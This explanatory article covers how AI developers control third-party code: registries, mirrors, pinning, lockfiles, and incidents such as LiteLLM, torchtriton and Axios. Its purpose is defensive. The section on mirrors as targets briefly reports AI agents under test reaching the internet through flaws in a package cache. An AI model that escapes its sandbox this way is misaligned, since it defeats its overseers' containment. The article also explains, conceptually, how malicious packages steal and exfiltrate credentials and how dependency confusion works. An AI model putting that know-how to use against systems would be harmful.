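# Vendoring, hermetic builds and review of third-party code at AI developers

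## How outside code reaches an AI developer's systems

Vendoring, hermetic builds and third-party code review are methods that software companies use to control code they did not write. Vendoring means keeping a copy of outside source code in the company's own repository and building from that copy. A hermetic build can use only its declared inputs, with no network access and no tools taken from the host machine. In review, a person or program examines outside code and decides whether to let it in.

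Companies that develop large AI models, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, run a great deal of third-party code, from libraries for matrix arithmetic to small command-line tools. Most of it is open source, and Enck notes in *Securing the Software Supply Chain* that open-source developers seldom have a contract with the firms that build on their work. The code runs on machines that hold model weights, unreleased source code and the keys to large computing clusters, so a single malicious release can give an attacker access to these without a direct break-in.

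### Packages, registries and dependencies

A package is a bundle of code with a name, a version number and a list of the other packages it needs. Programmers upload packages to a registry, a public service that distributes them, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. To install a package, a user gives its name to an installer, such as pip for Python, which downloads the package, everything on its list, everything on those packages' lists, and so on until nothing is missing. The packages on a program's own list are its direct dependencies. The packages that those need in turn are transitive dependencies, and the user may never have heard of them. Enck puts the usual total, direct and transitive, at tens to hundreds per project.

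Python packages come either as source archives or as wheels. A source archive contains the code that the programmers wrote, which the installer has to build on the user's machine. With a wheel, someone else has already done any compiling and the installer only unpacks the result, which saves a lot of time. However, a wheel may contain compiled machine code, and someone who has read every line of the public source still does not know whether the wheel was built from it.

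### What one install brings in

On a Linux server, the single command that installs PyTorch, a library for computing with large arrays of numbers on graphics processors (GPUs), brings in at least 27 packages, counting PyTorch itself. The 28 October release, *torch 2.15.0* (2026), has 14 direct dependencies. Seven are general-purpose Python packages, such as jinja2 (text templates) and sympy (algebra), and another, triton, is a compiler for GPU code. The remaining six come from NVIDIA. One of these "contains no software and only installs other packages", according to NVIDIA's *cuda-toolkit* page. PyTorch's installation includes ten of that package's optional parts, each a separate NVIDIA package. In addition, sympy needs mpmath, and jinja2 needs MarkupSafe. PyTorch lists neither as a dependency, but both appear in an older install log, *torch dependencies*.

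PyTorch's page on PyPI offers 28 files for this release, all of them prebuilt packages called wheels, totaling 9.0 GB. The wheel for an ordinary Linux server is about 539 MB. A company that wants to compile PyTorch itself has to get the source from GitHub and should expect the first build to take 30 to 60 minutes. None of the 28 files has a provenance attestation, a signed statement linking the file to a particular source and build service. PyPI makes no promise about the files either, and describes itself in a notice on the same page as "a repository for distributing packages, not a service for auditing them".

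PyTorch's list of dependencies also leaves some versions open. It requires exact versions of most of its NVIDIA packages but accepts any version of jinja2, so the same install command can bring in different code next week.

vLLM (2026), a library for serving language models to users, has more dependencies than PyTorch. Its version 0.21.0 had 69 direct dependencies, including PyTorch itself, a web framework, image-processing libraries and the client libraries of both OpenAI and Anthropic. vLLM fixes an exact version for only 16 of the 69. Its developers put out five releases between 18 April and 15 May 2026, which gives some idea of the pace that any system of checks has to keep up with.

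Even a complete list of dependencies would miss some code. Users who follow vLLM's installation guide run a second command after the install to fetch precompiled GPU routines. Larson (2025), in *Phantom Dependencies*, described how Python packages can also carry code in other languages, such as C or Rust, that never appears in the list of what a user installed.

### When package code runs

A package can run code before any program uses it. npm packages may include install scripts, which the installer runs automatically unless the user turns them off in npm's settings. Enck identifies these scripts as the primary attack vector for malicious packages on both npm and PyPI. pip runs no such script for a wheel, but to install from a source archive it has to run the package's build script, which can do anything the user can do. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Install vllm in Thor failed*,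 a user's install log shows vLLM's build script launching cmake, a build tool, on the user's machine. Builds also need other packages, and a log from piwheels (2025), a project that builds Python packages for the Raspberry Pi, shows pip installing these build dependencies. They run with the same permissions as the build script and need not appear in the finished program's list of dependencies.

Builds inside a company raise the same problem. The best-known case is xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. According to Enck's timeline, somebody using the name JiaT75 opened a GitHub account in 2021, submitted a first patch that October, and by February 2024 was able to add a backdoor through a malicious build script. The payload was in what looked like a binary test file. Other people discovered the backdoor on 28 March 2024. Reviewers could not have found it by reading only the program's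 ordinary source code, because the harmful code entered during the build.

Outside code can also run through files ending in .pth in Python's installed packages. When Python starts, it loads a module called site, which looks for these files. They tell Python where to find more code, one location per line, but Python also executes any line that begins with the word "import". The Python documentation's *site* page warns that this happens at every start, whether or not anything will use the package.

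In March 2026, attackers put a credential stealer in two versions of LiteLLM, a library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' AI models. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) compares the two. In 1.82.7 the stealer was in an ordinary module, so it ran only when a program imported that module, though the program didn't have to call any of the module's functions. In 1.82.8 it was in a .pth file, so once the package was installed, it ran the next time any Python program started in that environment, even one that didn't import LiteLLM. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM within hours.

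Python's maintainers are slowly closing this route. Python 3.15 deprecates import lines in .pth files, and Python 3.18 will ignore them. The replacement is a .start file, which names a function for Python to call at start-up. That should be easier to inspect than an arbitrary line of code, but a hostile package can still name a hostile function. The Python Steering Council approved the change in its *PEP 829* decision, but acknowledged there that the new files narrow one specific vector and leave the broader threat model largely unchanged. So a security team cannot clear a package just because no program calls it, since a package on the machine may already have run.

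### Where the code runs, and what it can reach

Third-party code normally runs with the permissions of whoever, or whatever, started it. The same bad package therefore does different damage in different places.

On training and serving clusters, outside code runs next to model weights, training data and, on serving machines, customers' requests. The computing time is also worth stealing. A large job starts the same software on many machines at once, so one mistake can affect all of them.

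Build and release pipelines are the automated systems that compile, test and publish a company's software. They hold signing keys and upload tokens, and an attacker who controls one can tamper with products before they reach customers. According to Enck, attackers who compromise GitHub Actions, a widely used pipeline service, can modify published files as the service builds them, change code in the repository, and steal secrets that let them make further changes to both.

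Workstations and notebooks (interactive documents in which researchers run code piece by piece) hold source code and whatever logins their owner has collected. People also use them to try out new packages. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports that security practitioners at a September 2025 meeting counted developers' machines, code editors and editor plug-ins as part of the supply chain they have to defend.

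Sandboxes, the isolated environments where AI agents work, are the newest of these places. A coding agent writes and runs programs, and may install packages that no person chose. A sandbox should hold little worth stealing, but the agent often needs a copy of the repository, a token for pushing its changes and some network access, all of which are useful to an attacker.

The March 2026 attackers sought data that could help them move from one system to another. *LiteLLM Got Owned* (2026) lists API keys, the SSH keys that open remote machines, Amazon cloud credentials, shell history and configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that schedules work on clusters. A Kubernetes configuration file on a researcher's laptop can contain the login for a cluster, so a thief who finds it may not need to attack the cluster itself. The scale of the attack is less certain. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM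 Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, put the possible toll at over 2,500 organizations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines, but wrote only that the releases "may have exposed" their credentials.

### How a dependency goes bad

- Stolen maintainer account: an attacker obtains an honest maintainer's password or upload token and publishes a bad version under the trusted name.
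- Hostile maintainer: a contributor earns a project's trust and then abuses it, as in the xz case.
- Look-alike name: an attacker publishes a package called "req7est" and waits for people who meant "request".
- Compromised build pipeline: an attacker gets into the system that builds and publishes a package, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026 by the account of Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.
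- Honest code with a vulnerability: nobody meant any harm, but a mistake in the code gives attackers a way in.

Attackers use other deceptive package names besides misspellings. In dependency confusion, an attacker registers the name of a company's internal package on a public registry, hoping that the company's systems will fetch the public one by mistake. Language models also sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can then create a package under the invented name. An AI developer whose agents install their own packages routinely faces this risk.

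Vulnerabilities are the hardest item on the list to keep up with. Enck cites a February 2026 result in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 found 500 high-severity vulnerabilities without guidance. Each vulnerability needs an update, but most defenses against malicious releases delay updates or make them less frequent.

### What the public can know about the defenses

The public evidence on how AI developers handle outside code consists of policies, talks, hiring pages and incident reports, not audits. Policies describe what a company intends and job advertisements what it would like to build, but neither establishes that a control covers every team. Incident reports, such as OpenAI's on a poisoned release of the JavaScript library Axios, are better evidence, but they exist only for failures that somebody noticed and chose to publish. Practitioners speak more freely in private. Rahman and colleagues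 describe a meeting of ten people from eight companies, held under a rule that forbids naming the participants or their employers, so its findings are evidence about the industry but can't be tied to any particular AI developer.

The table matches the main controls to the failures that each can address when it works as intended.

| Control | Failures it addresses |
|---|---|
| Internal mirror (a company-run server that replaces public registries) | Look-alike names; versions with known vulnerabilities, if the mirror blocks them |
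| Pinning (naming the exact version and file) | New bad releases from a stolen account, hostile maintainer or compromised pipeline, until someone updates the pin |
| Release-age delay (refusing very new versions) | The same bad releases, if somebody discovers them during the delay |
| Vendoring | Surprise changes by outsiders; vulnerabilities that the company can patch in its own copy |
| Review | Look-alike names; hostile changes and vulnerabilities that are visible in the source |
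| Hermetic build | Code that a build script tries to fetch without declaring it |
| Provenance attestations and reproducible builds (repeat builds that give identical files) | Files that do not match their source, after the theft of an account or an attack on a pipeline |
| Admission control (a check before a program starts on a cluster) | Software that skipped the earlier controls |
| Egress allowlist (a short list of permitted outside destinations) | Theft of data after any of the five failures |

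## Fetching packages through an internal mirror

An internal mirror is a company-run server that sits between the company's machines and the public registries. Engineers still use pip or npm, but a settings file directs the installer to the mirror instead of to PyPI or the npm registry. The company can then keep copies, record who downloaded what, and block packages in one place. It controls only the requests that reach the mirror, and installers can bypass it in ways that are easy to overlook.

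### How a download works

When a researcher installs a Python package through a mirror, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. pip reads its settings to find an index, which is the Python term for a server that lists packages and their files. The default is PyPI. The company's settings give the mirror's address instead.
2. pip asks the index for the package's file list. Each entry has a file name, a download address and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The mirror answers from a recent copy of the list or gets a fresh one from PyPI.
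3. pip drops the files that don't fit the machine or its version of Python, and picks the highest version that meets the request.
4. pip finds out what that version depends on and repeats steps 2 and 3 for each dependency. Some indexes offer this information as a small separate file, which, as Cloudsmith's *Speed up Python builds and improve reliability with PEP-658 support* explains, saves the installer from downloading whole packages just to read their requirements.
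5. pip requests the chosen files. The mirror sends its stored copy of each or, if it has none, downloads the file from PyPI, stores it and passes it on.
6. pip checks each file against the hash in the list and installs it.

The download addresses in step 2 have to point back to the mirror. If the mirror copies PyPI's list unchanged, machines will get the list from the mirror but download the files from outside. The check in step 6 catches a file damaged on the way, but an attacker who controls the mirror can change both the file and the list it is checked against. To catch that, the company has to check the file against a hash it recorded earlier, outside the mirror.

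### Caching proxies and curated stores

A caching proxy downloads a package the first time a machine requests it and serves the stored copy after that. Installs are faster, and they keep working when the registry is down or an author withdraws a package. Microsoft's *Secure Software Supply Chain Framework Practices* mentions "left-pad incidents" as a reason to keep copies, referring to a tiny npm package whose author removed it in 2016, breaking builds around the world. The proxy's log also shows which machines downloaded a release that later turned out to be bad. But a plain proxy doesn't vet what it fetches, so it will still deliver a look-alike package to an employee who mistypes a name.

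A curated store holds only packages that a person has approved or that have passed automatic checks. A request for anything else fails, including one for an unapproved package with a look-alike name. Microsoft recommends such stores because they give a company a place to scan for malware, check package metadata and apply lists of allowed and forbidden packages.

A curated store delays access to new packages and versions, and this affects research teams most. If a person had to approve every new version of the dozens of packages that PyTorch or vLLM depends on, researchers would wait or look for a way around the store. So a curated store for research needs to approve most updates automatically, with people reviewing mainly packages the company has never used. A company can also give researchers a caching proxy that blocks forbidden packages and holds back new releases for a set period, and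 keep the strictly curated store for production builds. The proxy is a weaker control than full curation, but researchers are more likely to use it.

### What Microsoft's framework asks for

Microsoft published requirements for this step in its Secure Supply Chain Consumption Framework (S2C2F). The company has used the framework internally since 2019 and released it in August 2022, according to SecurityWeek. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, took it over that November, as White and Wheeler announced in *OpenSSF Expands Supply Chain Integrity Efforts with S2C2F* (2022). The framework has eight areas of practice, beginning with "ingest", which covers how outside packages enter the company.

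Microsoft's *Maturity model implementation guide* sorts the requirements into four levels, each of which includes the ones below it. These are the parts that bear on mirrors:

- Level 1: install through package managers, keep a local copy of every package and maintain an inventory. A caching proxy provides the local copies.
- Level 2: secure the settings that tell installers where to look, check that files are intact, and audit whether developers use the approved route.
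- Level 3: make teams take packages only from a curated feed, scan for malware, and be able to block a named package.
- Level 4: rebuild packages from source on trusted machines.

Microsoft tells companies to aim for Level 3 and treats Level 4 as an aspiration. The order of the levels is sensible, since a curated feed is of little use while installers can still skip it. A company with only a proxy could meet the mirror requirements of Level 1 but may still be open to name confusion, because protection against it comes at Level 2. The framework doesn't establish which level Microsoft's own AI teams have reached.

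### Name confusion

Suppose a company has a private package called lab-sampler, at version 1.4. An outsider learns the name and uploads a different package called lab-sampler to PyPI as version 99.0. A researcher then installs lab-sampler without specifying a version. The installer and its settings determine which package the researcher gets. The table includes uv, a newer Python installer from Astral, whose rules differ from pip's.

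| Installer and settings | What it picks |
|---|---|
| pip with no company settings | 99.0, since pip asks only PyPI |
| pip with the mirror added to PyPI (`--extra-index-url`) | 99.0, the higher version |
| pip with the mirror alone (`--index-url`) | 1.4, if the mirror keeps the public lab-sampler out of its list |
| uv with the mirror added to PyPI, default strategy | 1.4, since uv stops at the first index that has the name |
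| uv, same indexes, "unsafe-first-match" | 1.4, but 99.0 if the request is for version 2 or later |
| uv, same indexes, "unsafe-best-match" | 99.0, as with pip |
| uv with lab-sampler tied to the mirror by name | 1.4 |

If an engineer adds the company's index to pip's settings alongside the public one, pip checks both without priority and takes the best version, according to its documentation. The engineer may expect pip to check the company's index first. An attacker can exploit this by uploading a higher version of an internal package to the public index. Asking for exactly version 1.4 doesn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker can upload a 1.4 too, and pip accepts the chosen version from any source. Recording the package's hash does solve it, because pip discards files with the wrong hash before it compares versions, as Stufft (2023) explains in *PEP 708*, a proposal to change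 how Python's package indexes work.

uv's default is safer but has a gap. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, when an index replies that it has no such package, uv always moves on to the next index, and users can't turn this off. So if someone deletes lab-sampler from the mirror, or a colleague asks for it before anyone has uploaded it, uv installs 99.0. Making the mirror uv's default index removes PyPI from the search and closes the gap.

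With a single index, the server determines which of the two packages pip can see. Mirror software can often combine private and public packages in one index. If it merges both sets of files under the name lab-sampler, pip finds 1.4 and 99.0 in the same list and picks 99.0 again. Stufft therefore advises companies to copy the public packages they need into their own index, keep public projects from merging with private ones, and have employees use only that index. A post in the Python forum thread *Dependency notation including the index URL* points out that a private index can hide a public package of the same name, but pip will find the public package again if it also checks another index that offers it.

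Scopes are a neater solution for npm packages. A scope is a name prefix under which only its owner can publish on the public registry. A company can claim a scope, give all its private packages that prefix, and write one rule that sends every request for the prefix to the mirror.

These attacks work against companies with good security teams. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan described using the method to get harmless code into apps used by 35 large technology firms, including Apple and Microsoft (Schneier, *Dependency Confusion*, 2021). Private package names were easy to find, and Duo describes how Birsan collected them from JavaScript files the companies had put online. A Microsoft employee, quoted by The Stack, said on Twitter that Birsan got in through internal packages for testing infrastructure, whose names nobody had reserved on the public registry. Birsan earned over $130,000 in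 bug bounties, according to Willison's *10th February 2021* (2021).

Python developers disagree about whether pip is at fault. Brabban, in *How to get pwned with --extra-index-url*, calls the option unsafe and complains that pip's maintainers have refused to change it, although the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it with a severity rating of "high". Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, argues in effect that pip's rule is fine when all the indexes are equally trustworthy, for instance when they are copies of one another, and that the danger comes from adding one that isn't. uv ranks the indexes, but Stufft rejected that fix for pip, partly because the Python community had spent over 15 years teaching users that the order has no meaning, and partly because a wrong order fails silently. Stufft instead proposed that the installer stop with an error when two indexes offer a package with the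 same name, unless the indexes declare that it is the same project. Python's maintainers accepted that plan only provisionally, pending working versions in pip, PyPI and at least one other index. A company therefore can't rely on the installer to protect it and has to get its own settings right.

### The torchtriton compromise

The best-known case in AI software came at the end of 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, which are daily test versions, needed a package called torchtriton that the developers distributed from their own index. Users were meant to combine that index with PyPI, where nobody had claimed the name. Somebody uploaded a malicious torchtriton to PyPI, and pip began installing it instead of the real one.

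PyTorch (2022) reported on 31 December that anyone who installed a nightly build on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December could have received the malicious package. Users of the stable releases were not affected. The developers learned of the malicious package at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. A user in the forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* noted that the change removing torchtriton from PyTorch's code went in at 22:49 GMT, about six hours later.

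PyTorch attributed the mix-up to PyPI taking precedence over other indexes. pip's documentation describes no such precedence, so pip more likely chose the copy on PyPI because it had a higher version number, as with lab-sampler 99.0.

The package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the user's name and all environment variables, where many people keep API keys. It also read the user's Git settings, everything in the SSH key folder and the first 1,000 files in the home directory, skipping files of about 100 kB or more, a limit far above the size of an SSH key. It sent the data out disguised as encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn site names into network addresses. The program ran only when something imported triton, which PyTorch did not do by default, so some people who installed the package will have lost nothing. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader later denied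 any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, but the victims could not verify the deletion and would have had to replace their keys anyway.

PyTorch's developers renamed the torchtriton dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a placeholder under the new name on PyPI so nobody else could take it. They also withdrew every nightly build that depended on torchtriton and asked PyPI's security team for control of the old name. By version 2.7.0, the install command on PyTorch's website used `--index-url`, so pip looked only at PyTorch's index.

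That safer setting can make installs fail. PyTorch's index also carries common packages such as numpy (a library for numerical arrays) so that it can work alone, but it has some of them only in older versions. Arampatzis reports in *uv* that when users add this index to their settings, uv finds numpy there, does not look for a newer version on PyPI, and stops with an error. Arampatzis's fix is to switch to "unsafe-best-match", which gets numpy installed but brings back the rule that made the torchtriton attack possible. Astral documents a better fix, which is to have uv take only PyTorch from PyTorch's index and all other packages from PyPI.

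An internal mirror might not have stopped the malicious torchtriton package. A proxy that combined PyTorch's index with PyPI and offered the highest version of each package would have delivered the malicious file to every machine that requested the package. A curated store would have blocked it unless somebody approved it, but people who install nightly builds want that day's code and are the least likely to accept a wait.

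### What a mirror does not do

A mirror can ensure that a package comes from the right source, but it can't detect whether that source has been hacked. Dietrich and White (2026) recount in *No Snake Oil* how attackers took over the release process of ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, and added a cryptocurrency miner to its official wheels on PyPI. A caching proxy would have served those wheels like any other release, and so would a curated store that approved new versions of known packages without examining them.

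A mirror can prolong an attack. Astral notes that PyPI lets others cache its file lists for ten minutes, but marks the files themselves as unchanging and safe to cache for over 11 years. If PyPI pulls a malicious release after a few hours, the mirror's list will soon reflect that, but its copy of the file may stay available to any machine whose lockfile still points to it. Microsoft tells companies to delete a malicious component from the package cache as well as from developers' machines and production services. Installers keep caches too, so PyTorch's developers told affected users to clear pip's cache after uninstalling torchtriton. A company should practice removing a package from all these places before an attack, because a security team that has only blocked a version at the mirror may believe it has finished.

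Some code never passes through the mirror, because pip can also install directly from a Git repository or an archive URL.

### The mirror as a target

Nearly every machine in the company may fetch code from the mirror and run it, so an attacker who can alter files on the mirror could compromise many machines without breaking into each one. Mirrors also tend to have network connections that other internal systems lack, because they must connect to both the public registries and the machines that are supposed to be cut off from those registries.

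Mirror software has flaws like any other software. The security page for JFrog, which makes the widely used mirror product Artifactory, lists 43 vulnerabilities published between 27 July and 28 August 2026, compared with one in the nearly two years before that. The jump probably reflects a much harder search for flaws more than a sudden decline in the product. Some of the flaws were serious, though. One could let an outsider without a login get untrusted package content into the cache. Another could give administrator rights to anyone with network access under the default configuration. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) relayed reports that attackers were already exploiting the second flaw in September. In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that AI agents it was testing had reached the internet through flaws in its package cache.

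Companies that run their own copy of such software must quickly install the fixes themselves. They can also limit what an attacker could gain from an undiscovered flaw, mainly by following three rules.

Production builds, ordinary research and sandboxes that run untrusted code should each use a separate instance of the mirror. If they share one, a sandboxed program that finds a flaw in it can tamper with packages that go into the company's products. Files should move only from more trusted instances to less trusted ones. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI commits to something similar and says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that support high-risk workloads. Running several instances takes storage and staff time, and each needs its own updates.

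**Each workload should have its own read-only credential**, because a job that installs packages has no reason to upload or delete them. Administrators can then see in the logs which job fetched what, and if the credentials are short-lived, a stolen one soon stops working. Old upload permissions are easy to forget, and JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) advises customers to "assume that any accessible resource will be found and used". Administrators should also check what "read-only" covers, because a request for a new package makes a caching proxy write to its cache, and some products treat this as a separate permission. After a cache-poisoning flaw in Artifactory in 2024, BeyondMachines' *JFrog Artifactory repository manager vulnerability allows cache poisoning attack* recommended taking that permission away from anonymous users.

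An untrusted job should get only files that the mirror already holds, and a separate process that the job can't influence should do the downloading. Otherwise the job can make the mirror contact the internet on its behalf. OpenAI now limits high-risk and untrusted workloads to a cached service and permits live fetching for other research only case by case. It enforces this with firewalls that neither the workloads nor the services can change. A job that needs a missing package will fail until someone adds it, which is tolerable for a planned test with a known list of packages but much more disruptive for a coding agent doing open-ended work.

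### Testing for ways around the mirror

At Level 2 and above, S2C2F requires an audit of the approved route. An assessor should start with the machines rather than the policy. StepSecurity, which sells tools for such audits, distinguishes between how a machine is configured and what a job actually contacted, and an audit needs both. Settings vary by machine and by installer, so a laptop can have pip set up correctly while npm still points at the public registry. In a post on auditing package settings, StepSecurity warns that one such laptop is enough to let an attack in.

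An assessor can check pip's settings fairly safely by running it with `--dry-run`, `--ignore-installed` and `--report`. Pip then reports what it would install, without installing anything, and the assessor can check where each file would have come from. It is wise to add `--only-binary=:all:`, which restricts pip to wheels, because pip may otherwise run a source archive's build code to find the package's dependencies. To test for name confusion, the assessor can use the harmless public packages that Brabban provides, or put a test package on the mirror and a higher version of it on PyPI, then request it with every installer in use.

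Good settings show only that people use the mirror by default. A user can override them by typing another index's address on the command line. The assessor should therefore try this on each kind of machine (laptop, notebook server, build machine, cluster node, agent sandbox), along with a Git address, a direct link to an archive and a plain download tool. The network should block every attempt, which on developers' machines usually requires an egress allowlist. If any attempt succeeds, using the mirror is optional on that kind of machine.

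Another useful test is to cut a machine off from the mirror, clear its local caches and try to install something. The installation should fail. Sarahan notes that when pip can't reach one index, it prints a warning and continues with any others it has, so if the installation succeeds, the machine has a second source, possibly one nobody knew about.

Finally, the assessor can compare what is installed with what the mirror delivered. On a sample of machines, every third-party package should match a file in the mirror's download log, by hash where possible. Some mismatches will be innocent, such as packages that arrived inside a ready-made system image, but every mismatched package entered the company by a route that the mirror doesn't control. A clean result won't stay valid for long where researchers rebuild their environments every week. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly check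 whether its controls still work, and the tests described here are simple enough to run the same way.

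## Pinning exact files and deciding when to update

A mirror controls where a package comes from, but the project's own files determine which version is installed, and many projects leave that choice to the installer. In March 2026, the malicious releases of LiteLLM and of Telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under four hours. lilMONSTER, a security consultancy, gives that figure in a summary of PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and adds that 40 to 50% of users had not pinned a version. The Hacker News reports that the security company GitGuardian counted 1,750 Python packages whose settings would have pulled in the malicious versions automatically.

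### From version ranges to file hashes

Suppose a project needs fastgrid, a made-up package, which in turn needs another one called gridparse. The loosest common way to ask for it is a version range:

```
fastgrid>=2.1,<3
```

The installer takes the newest version in the range, so an attacker who steals the maintainer's upload token only has to publish 2.9.9, and every fresh install will fetch it. Ranges are popular because they deliver bug fixes just as automatically. npm writes a range by default when a developer adds a package, as He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) note in *Pinning Is Futile*.

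Malicious code can also get past a careful reviewer when a script doesn't pin exact versions of its dependencies. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a January 2026 demonstration by SafeDep researchers, who used a Python script that lists its own dependencies in a comment. At the time of review, the script is harmless, and the package it names is also harmless or doesn't exist yet. The attacker later publishes a malicious version of the package. The next time somebody runs the script with uv, the tool installs that version, even though the script hasn't changed.

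An exact version prevents this for the package it names:

```
fastgrid==2.1.0
```

However, the version of gridparse is still not fixed, because fastgrid's own dependency list may accept any version of it. An attacker may also be able to add a file to an existing version on PyPI. One version can have many wheels, and pip prefers a compatible wheel over a source archive, so a malicious wheel for a platform that had none would take precedence over the legitimate source archive. PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days, according to Willison (2026), which narrows this gap.

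A lockfile lists the whole set, transitive dependencies included:

```
fastgrid==2.1.0
gridparse==0.4.2
```

A tool writes this file, which for a real project can run to hundreds of entries. The attacker now has to change what a machine receives under a name and version that the project already uses, for instance by tampering with the mirror. File hashes stop that as well:

```
fastgrid==2.1.0 --hash=sha256:7d1e...
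gridparse==0.4.2 --hash=sha256:c09a...
```

pip rejects any file with a different hash, whoever served it. But a matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since somebody locked it. A project that locked one of the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 would have had a perfectly valid hash for a bad file.

The lockfile also needs protection, because anyone who can edit it can replace a version and its hash together. Few reviewers will read hundreds of changed hashes in a proposed update, but a program can check them by fetching each named version from the mirror and comparing its hash with the one in the lockfile.

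### Hash checking and the standard lockfile

pip checks locked hashes for all packages or for none. If a single line in the requirements file has a hash, pip demands a hash and an exact version for everything it installs, and it stops if one is missing. Without any hashes in the file, pip has only the index's own list to check against.

uv stores hashes in its own lockfile, uv.lock, and checks them when it installs. Its pip-compatible commands are more lenient: they check the hashes they find but let through a package that has none, unless the user adds `--require-hashes`. An assessor can test for this by deleting one hash from a copy of the file and seeing whether the installation still succeeds.

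Researchers often install a colleague's unreleased code directly from a Git repository, and neither installer can check a hash for a package installed this way. The nearest equivalent is to specify the full commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the repository.

For years every Python tool had its own lockfile format. Real Python explains that requirements.txt, the most widely used, is more an implementation detail of pip than a standard. *PEP 751* (Cannon, 2024) proposed a common format, pylock.toml, which Python's maintainers accepted on 31 March 2025. A pylock.toml file can hold several sets of dependencies and, according to Pipenv's *PEP 751 pylock.toml Support*, includes file hashes by default.

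Support for pylock.toml is still uneven. pip has been able to write the file since version 25.1 and install from it since 26.1 (the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *What is PEP 751* lists the versions). But pip labels both features experimental, and the files it writes are valid only for the Python version and platform that produced them. A comparison in the Python forum thread *Help me shake out pip-lock* rates the equivalent commands in uv and PDM, another Python packaging tool, as stable. Unlike pip, both can cover several platforms at once. A company can use pylock.toml to pass a finished set of dependencies from one tool to another, but for now the tool that selects them will probably keep its own format too.

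### Why machine-learning software is hard to lock

PyTorch publishes separate wheels for machines without a GPU and for different versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for GPU programming. The wheels share a version number but have different suffixes, such as 2.7.0+cpu, 2.7.0+cu126 and 2.7.0+cu128. Python's version rules ignore the suffix when a request omits it, so `torch==2.7.0` matches all three and doesn't identify a single program or file.

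A researcher may write code on a Mac, test it on a Linux workstation and train on a cluster with a newer CUDA toolkit. Each machine needs different wheels and often different NVIDIA packages. One lockfile can serve all of them only if the tool can record alternatives and which ones conflict. uv and PDM let a project declare such conflicts, but pip's lock command does not, so a pip user needs a separate lockfile for each kind of machine.

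PyTorch also distributes many of these wheels from its own indexes, and a lockfile that records only names and versions doesn't identify which index to use. If two indexes carry the same version, the installer's settings determine which file it installs. This can cause the same problem as torchtriton, where pip installed a malicious package from PyPI instead of PyTorch's own. Recording hashes in the lockfile pins the exact file, if every index publishes them or the company computes its own.

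Packages that compile on the user's machine are the hardest to lock. The hash covers the source archive, but the program that runs also depends on the compiler, the CUDA headers and the version of PyTorch present during the build. The lockfile may also omit build dependencies and anything added in a later step, such as vLLM's precompiled GPU routines. A company can avoid much of this by compiling such a package once, putting the finished wheel on its mirror and locking that wheel's hash. Researchers then also skip the compilation, which gives them a reason to use the locked version.

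### OpenAI and the Axios release

Build pipelines have dependencies of their own. GitHub Actions runs workflows, which are lists of steps, and a step can call an "action", a piece of third-party code in somebody else's repository. The workflow can name the action in two ways:

```
uses: example/setup-tool@v5
uses: example/setup-tool@8f4b7c...
```

`v5` is a floating tag, a label that the repository's owner can move to different code at any time. The other line gives a commit hash (40 characters in full), which always refers to the same code.

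On 31 March 2026 attackers used the npm account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, to publish two malicious versions, 1.14.1 and 0.30.4, within 39 minutes. These affected projects on both the current and older release lines. Each version added a dependency, plain-crypto-js, which installed a backdoor on Windows, macOS or Linux. Google attributed the attack to a North Korean group. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* (2026) reports that Axios has over 100 million downloads a week and that the security company Huntress found signs of compromise on 135 machines, though the malicious versions were available for only a few hours.

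One of the affected systems was a GitHub Actions workflow that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) states that the workflow downloaded and ran Axios 1.14.1. The workflow had access to the certificate that identifies ChatGPT Desktop, Codex, Codex CLI and the Atlas browser as OpenAI's software, and to the credentials for notarization, Apple's malware check for Mac software. With both, an attacker could have passed off malware as a genuine OpenAI application.

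OpenAI judged that the malware probably did not steal the certificate, citing when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, the order of the job's steps and unnamed "other mitigating factors". This suggests that the malware ran before the job received the certificate, but OpenAI published no timeline, so outsiders can't check. OpenAI also said it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

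OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway, which took a lot of work. It hired a forensics firm, rebuilt all the affected Mac applications, reviewed every past notarization and worked with Apple to block new ones under the old certificate. Every Mac user had to update the applications by 8 May, after which older versions would lose support and might stop working. OpenAI could not simply revoke the certificate on 10 April, the day of the announcement, because macOS might then have blocked new downloads and first launches of OpenAI's genuine applications.

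OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfigured workflow that named an action by a floating tag instead of a commit hash and set no minimum release age for new packages. It didn't explain how the tag led to Axios being installed. Pinning the action would have kept out Axios 1.14.1 only if the pinned code also pinned the version of Axios, since an action can install fresh packages every time it runs. A one-day delay on new packages would have been enough by itself, because researchers found the attack about three hours after release, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Dependency cooldowns*. A job that holds a signing key also has little reason to install anything from a public registry, since it can receive finished files from an earlier job and just sign them.

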